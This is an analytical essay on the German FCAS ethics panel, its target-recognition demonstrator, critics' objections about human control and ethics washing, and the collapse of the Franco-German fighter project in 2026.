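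Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, tried to connect percentages with military rules. He noted that military reports already use "possibly" for probabilities below 30 percent, "likely" for 30 to 90 and "probable" for more than 90. All four vehicles in the mock-up would count as "likely", so these words would not help an operator choose between them. He also considered a threshold below which a system could not attack automatically, but recognised that this might imply that hitting two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. In his view, software could check the simpler rules of engagement, but proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military gain, could not be turned into an algorithm.

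### What the engineers built

Airbus paid for the demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* stated that the demonstrator's goal was to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS, and listed former fighter pilots among those working on it. According to Koch and Grohs (2023) in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, the panel discussed version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023.

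*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting demonstrator, which runs in a web browser. It plays an artificial video from Airbus's pilot training environment, in which military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. Airbus's target recognition software marks suspected air defence vehicles, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or flags it for further investigation.

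A heatmap beside the video, produced by a method called LIME, shows which parts of the image mattered most to the software. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records how the software's answer changes, and fits a simple model that shows which areas made the difference. The user can then check whether the highlighted object is a cannon, which is a reason to agree with the software, or a crane that the software has mistaken for one.

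The team needed such a method because Airbus supplied the recognition software as a black box that they could not inspect. Part of it is a neural network of the kind Koch had warned about in 2020. LIME partly meets his concern, but it shows which parts of an image influenced the software's result, not whether the result was correct. The user still has to recognise the cannon, which may be impossible in exactly the cases where the software is most useful. The German air force had confirmed, for instance, that finding the target in the panel's scenario was "hopeless" without AI. By October 2022 the panel had also heard that clever camouflage could deceive the software, according to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022).

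Koch's more ambitious design had included functions that Osswald and colleagues do not mention. Users were to do the search both with and without AI, so that engineers could compare the results. Users could also ask which sensor had been decisive and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement.

The program collects users' reactions, and Koch and Grohs planned to get feedback from the air force in a prototyping laboratory. But neither the paper nor the panel's minutes include any results from users, such as the number of testers, their error rates or the time they took. In October 2021 participants had rightly asked whether the tool reduces errors and whether it creates new ones, but the published work doesn't answer either question.

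Australian researchers have since run a test of this kind. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battles, with and without software that labels what is on the screen. The labels made no significant difference. However, the scenes were fairly simple and the participants trusted their own eyes. Someone looking for a camouflaged SA-22 can't do that, so the result is weak evidence about whether FCAS operators would act on the software's mistakes.

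The demonstrator only begins to meet Sauer's standard. The heatmap helps a user judge a single alarm, but the user would need tested error rates for different terrain, weather and camouflage to foresee a weapon's effects. The buttons let a user reject a target, but the simulation ends before anyone fires, so it can't show whether a person could still stop an attack.

### Who decides?

Critics writing in Ethik und Militär in 2024 rejected the whole approach. They argued that operators must either check every alarm thoroughly, and lose most of the speed that automation was supposed to bring, or trust the software.

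The invented example suggests that the critics are too pessimistic about speed. Checking all 200 trucks for 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, while checking 13 alarms takes six and a half. Software that narrows the search therefore saves a lot of time even if a person checks everything it flags. But nobody checks the trucks it leaves out. If it misses each SA-22 with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, it will overlook at least one of the four in about a third of such missions. Engineers can lower the alarm threshold to catch more of them, but the software will then flag more harmless trucks. The critics are right that the choice of threshold shapes everything the operator sees, and that someone else usually makes it.

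They also pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them. Training and instructions to double-check don't reliably prevent it, and a precise-looking figure such as "83 percent" may make it worse. Their example was the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War. The panel's minutes of October 2022 and March 2023 instead describe Patriot as a system whose 30 years of automation had raised no significant issues because people perform the critical functions. The friendly aircraft it shot down are strong evidence against that claim, since having a person perform those functions is not enough if the person believes a false alarm.

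The critics' deepest objection was that responsibility is shared, because no single person or machine in a complex system makes a decision alone. Designers choose the training data and the threshold, the software selects what to highlight, and the operator reacts to what is on the screen. The critics therefore thought it inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors, and doubted that real control would be feasible even at a slower pace.

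This is a good argument against blaming everything on the person who pressed "Confirm", but it doesn't follow that nobody decided anything. A particular engineer or officer set the threshold, and someone approved the software for that kind of mission. Investigators could identify these people if the system kept a record of who set what, which version was running, and what the operator saw and for how long.

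In March 2023 a participant asked who is responsible when the human in the loop makes a mistake. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the answer was that failures could occur anywhere in the chain of command and that there would be investigations. The panel had already noted that documentation helps in analysing unforeseen events, but its minutes do not specify what an FCAS aircraft would have to record.

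## How the panel was received and what became of it, 2020 to 2026

The panel's public launch in May 2020 was well received. Reporters mostly repeated what the members told them, including that nobody had done this before. In April the organisers had written that no earlier major German defence project had built ethics in from the start. At the launch Reimund Neugebauer, the president of the Fraunhofer research society, also spoke of a first for Germany, according to Tran. Koch made the broader claim that FCAS would have an ethical dimension at its heart "for the very first time in history", as quoted by the defence news service Janes (2020).

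Koch's version is too broad to check. The German version is more plausible, and the newspaper Die Welt accepted a similar one, contrasting the panel with arms makers elsewhere who prefer to advance their big projects in secret. The organisers reprinted that passage on the panel's home page, the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. Tran was less enthusiastic, and began by noting that cultural differences between France and Germany might cause trouble for ethical rules that Airbus drew up.

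The panel was also less spontaneous than the coverage suggested. The German defence ministry had commissioned a concept study for FCAS from Airbus and Dassault, which required that people from different parts of society accompany the development from an ethical and legal perspective. The theologian Ueberschär quoted this requirement in *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde* and thought the panel was apparently there to meet it. Funke, from the same ministry, nevertheless thanked Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE for "proactively initiating" a broad debate. Both may be right, because the sentence Ueberschär quoted doesn't specify who should convene such a group. It also doesn't oblige anyone to take the group's advice.

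### Critics of the aircraft and critics of the panel

Some critics had no particular objection to the panel because they opposed FCAS altogether. Lühr Henken, a spokesman for a German peace network, gave a talk typical of this position in March 2021. In *Zur Aktualität und Brüchigkeit von FCAS*, Henken (2021) put the cost to German taxpayers at about €150 billion, including €30 billion for development, and predicted an arms race. He wanted the money spent on hunger, inequality and the climate. He called the dispute over how far AI influences human decisions very important but skipped it for lack of time, and he never mentioned the panel. Better human control would not have satisfied him, because it would not have made FCAS cheaper.

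In an undated sketch for the panel, Ueberschär asked whether it made sense to tie up billions in a project that might become "the Berlin airport of the Franco-German arms industry", too ambitious, hugely expensive, and out of date before it could take off. She weighed this against the threat from autocratic states and Germany's duty to help protect partners such as Poland and Lithuania, but left the dilemma open.

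The most detailed outside criticism of the panel came in December 2023 from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an association in Tübingen that opposes militarisation. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, Marischka (2023) attacked both the aircraft and the panel. Because so much about the project was secret, he relied heavily on the panel's slides and minutes to find out what AI in FCAS might do, which is a point in favour of publishing them.

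Marischka granted that the panel seriously wanted to keep people in decisions about lethal force and to guarantee this through the design. He doubted that it would succeed, because human checks take time, and he asked why France and Spain should commit to an aircraft that would lose to its rivals in combat and on the export market. Hoke's insistence that FCAS must be exportable makes this a reasonable worry. In the panel's joint article, the signatories had agreed that FCAS must be able to compete, but they hoped that engineers could combine heavy automation with human decisions. Marischka thought that if speed and human decisions really conflicted, speed would take priority.

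He was less fair to the demonstrator. He described a user who can order an attack, ignore the target or ask for another look, with rules of engagement that might set the necessary percentage, and concluded that "responsible human control" apparently consisted of this. But by October 2021 the designers had replaced "Engage" with "Confirm", and one view in the minutes was that the rules would never settle which percentage is enough. His complaint that he saw no sign in the panel's documents that the system would estimate possible civilian casualties was fairer. Koch had argued that no algorithm could weigh civilian harm against military gain. That may be so, but a pilot who has to weigh them still needs to know who is near the target.

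Marischka's harshest charge was that the panel was working towards a very broad idea of human control and a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons. If control is defined broadly enough and autonomous weapons narrowly enough, a government can support a ban on those weapons without giving anything up. He pointed to an article in which Koch, the novelist Nora Bossong and General Ansgar Rieks had called the term "autonomous weapon systems" deliberately misleading. He thought the panel was probably doing a disservice to international efforts at regulation.

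This fits those three better than it fits Sauer. Sauer also avoids the term, but for the opposite purpose. He wanted to require human control over every weapon so that nobody could escape the rule by arguing about a definition. The defence ministry's 2026 guideline shows that Marischka was right to worry about narrow definitions, but it doesn't show that the ministry took its definition from the panel.

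He also listed subjects that the panel had largely left out. One was electronic warfare, in which software is increasingly used to jam, deceive and hide without human input. He considered this a serious gap because France wanted the fighter to carry nuclear weapons. Another was whether a person must approve an attack on an uncrewed enemy machine. He credited Sauer's 2018 paper with at least touching on this question, since it treats automatic defence against incoming missiles and shells as acceptable.

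### A panel hosted by the manufacturer

Airbus hoped to build the aircraft whose ethics the panel was discussing. One of the panel's two organisers and one of its two press contacts worked for the company. The obvious objection is that a host with a stake in the outcome can influence who is invited, what they discuss and what the public can read. Marischka noted Airbus's leading role but did not base an argument on it. Ueberschär came closer to this objection when she asked what political legitimacy the choice of members had.

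The organisers could reply that members were unpaid, did not have to agree with the hosts, and included people such as Sauer who had long campaigned for binding rules. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Airbus was buying opinions, but the hosts still had influence over the agenda. Sauer's presence also helped both sides, because he could raise objections in front of the chief architect of FCAS, and Airbus could point to a well-known arms control scholar on the panel whether or not anybody acted on what he said.

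Ueberschär was more concerned about secrecy. Good advice on FCAS requires knowledge of how its designers intend to program it, including the rules for its use and what it should be able to do, and the state has good reasons to keep this information from an outside group. She thought the panel might have some effect if it got the information, but would otherwise stick to generalities, have little or no effect, and risk becoming an "Ethikwaschmaschine", an ethics washing machine, with little credibility.

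Published minutes are only a partial reply, because a group can publish everything it discusses without discussing what matters. For example, the team that built the demonstrator had to treat Airbus's target recognition software as a black box, although this software was what the panel wanted to understand. The minutes also mostly omit speakers' names, so outsiders can't tell whether Airbus's people ever changed their minds.

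An example of the panel changing the aircraft would easily refute the charge of ethics washing. The change from "Engage" to "Confirm" is weaker evidence. It followed a meeting at which participants had criticised the first sketch, and it makes a real difference to what the user is asked to do, but it was made to a simulation, and the designers may have had other reasons for it.

More influence would have brought a different problem, because FCAS was answerable to ministers and parliaments and nobody had elected the panel. Ueberschär observed that a group outside the official process is freer to choose its subjects and judge independently, but that its influence on a project under democratic control then becomes questionable. A panel without influence would avoid that problem but be of little use to engineers. It helped that the panel's members included officials and Airbus managers, who could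 take an idea into the proper channels and answer for it there.

Ueberschär thought the panel's best chance was to stir up a critical public debate that would lead to better political decisions. By that measure, the panel started well and then faded. The only dates on its website's press list are April and May 2020, and most of the headlines are about the launch.

### France and Spain

Three countries were developing the system, so a German debate alone could not settle its ethics. At the launch, panel member Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, spoke of "pronounced divergences" between France, which was more open to AI and autonomy in weapons, and the more cautious Germany. She hoped the panel would explore compromises and red lines. Tran also quoted the French researcher Jean-Pierre Maulny, who thought the two countries had to discuss the issue together: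 "If not, there will be incomprehension." Maulny expected this to be difficult because France believed it was already behind in AI, and long talks with Germany might slow it down further.

France's armed forces ministry had set up its own ethics committee under the senior civil servant Bernard Pêcheur. Its 18 members included lawyers, doctors, engineers and historians. It first met on 10 January 2020, between the German panel's first meeting and its public launch. General Jean-Paul Breton, who led the French operational study on FCAS, said that the programme came under this committee, which would begin with a national study.

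The French committee belonged to a ministry and covered defence technology in general, so it had a clear official mandate and no manufacturer as host. The German panel dealt with one weapon, and the weapon's architect took part in the discussions. The two bodies could have complemented each other, and the organisers promised to take the debate across borders. A Spanish officer attended the meeting in October 2021, but the panel's membership list includes nobody from a French or Spanish ministry, company or university. The institutions on the list are German, except for Franke's think tank and one researcher's institution in Zurich.

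For the engineers, Grohs's modular software was a way around the disagreement, because each country could load its own rules. That works as long as each country flies alone. In a joint mission over a shared combat cloud, a French aircraft might act on a target that German software had found, or the other way round, and the partners would need to know whose standard applied to each step.

### After March 2023

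Janes reported in 2020 that the panel would last as long as the programme. The latest minutes on its website are from the meeting of 31 March 2023. At the planned rate of two meetings a year, the panel should have met about six more times before the joint fighter project ended. It may have kept meeting without publishing minutes, but it would then have given up its main answer to the charge of ethics washing.

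The website also seems to have had little attention. In May 2026 it still gave Sauer's old post as a senior researcher and presented FCAS as Europe's most strategic defence programme, a month before the programme lost its fighter jet.

### The end of the joint fighter

Airbus and Dassault had been quarrelling for years. In March 2021 Henken wrote, drawing on German press reports, that they still disagreed on about ten of a hundred work packages, and that one of the open questions was who would decide on the stealth technology and the electronic flight controls. He expected them to agree fairly soon. At the end of 2023, Marischka thought it rather unlikely that FCAS would be completed as planned.

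In early June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Macron discussed the project on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. German officials announced this on 8 June. In *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, Sprenger (2026) blamed years of disputes between Airbus and Dassault over leadership and intellectual property. The governments also wanted different aircraft. Rinke reported that Merz saw no German need for a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and had publicly questioned whether his air force needed a crewed fighter of this generation.

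Neither Rinke nor Sprenger mentioned a dispute over autonomy. France and Germany did differ on it, as Franke had said, but they fell out over who would build the aircraft and what it was for before they had to settle how autonomous it could be.

The network, the part of FCAS that survived, raised the hardest questions about human control because it makes it hard to say who decided on a strike, whichever fighter the pilot sits in. A German official told the news agency AFP that the "actual core of FCAS" would continue as a European system, and described it as a nervous system connecting aircraft, drones and other components, according to Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*. Rinke's source expected the remaining systems, including the combat cloud, to keep the name FCAS, largely so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. Calling the network the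 core was convenient for the same reason.

### Three countries without a common fighter

General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told parliament in October that the Rafale's successor would be a national project, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*. The aircraft should fly conventional missions by 2040 and carry a new nuclear missile by 2050. The 2027 budget provides €2.74 billion for a phase leading to a flying prototype, according to Großwald's *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format* (2026).

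Bellanger said the years spent on FCAS "haven't been wasted", because France could reuse the work on stealth, drones and the cloud. Christian Mölling, a member of the expert panel, had similarly argued in a 2023 radio interview that it would do no great harm if the project failed before producing the final aircraft, because the experience gained with new technology was valuable in itself. Bellanger also insisted that France "absolutely continue" working with Germany on the combat cloud, and said both air force chiefs wanted common operational requirements for it. Those requirements would be a good place to specify who must approve what before a strike.

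In Germany, Airbus and seven other companies formed a group called Team Gen 6 within days of the collapse. Their FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026, and they warned that a gap in funding would cause an "irreversible" loss of expertise. Indra and other Spanish companies made a similar appeal to their own government. Both groups wanted to work with foreign partners.

Defence minister Boris Pistorius has ruled out a purely German fighter. In early November he named two options, as dpa-AFX reported in *Pistorius* (2026), and promised a decision in principle by the end of March 2027. Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop an aircraft for the early 2040s with other European partners. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) treated Spain as a certain partner in the second option and Sweden's Saab as a possible one.

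The second option has been gaining supporters in Germany. Linnemann (2026) reported in *Schweden oder Briten* that a defence ministry paper apparently favoured Sweden and Spain over Britain. Volker Mayer-Lay, who handles air force matters for the Christian Democrats in parliament, wants the same partners and perhaps Canada, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026). At the end of November, Airbus employee representatives warned that Germany would have a subordinate role in GCAP, as Satam (2026) reported in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*.

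The choice also affects how far Germany could still apply the panel's idea of writing ethical demands into a design from the start. A new European aircraft would give German engineers another chance to do this. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, and its members worry that a newcomer would cause delay, so they have little reason to reopen settled decisions. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status. Kington (2026) reports in *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* that Italy strongly denied opposing a full partnership, though Linnemann wrote that Italy saw observer status as a first step towards membership. As an observer, Germany would have no say in the design.
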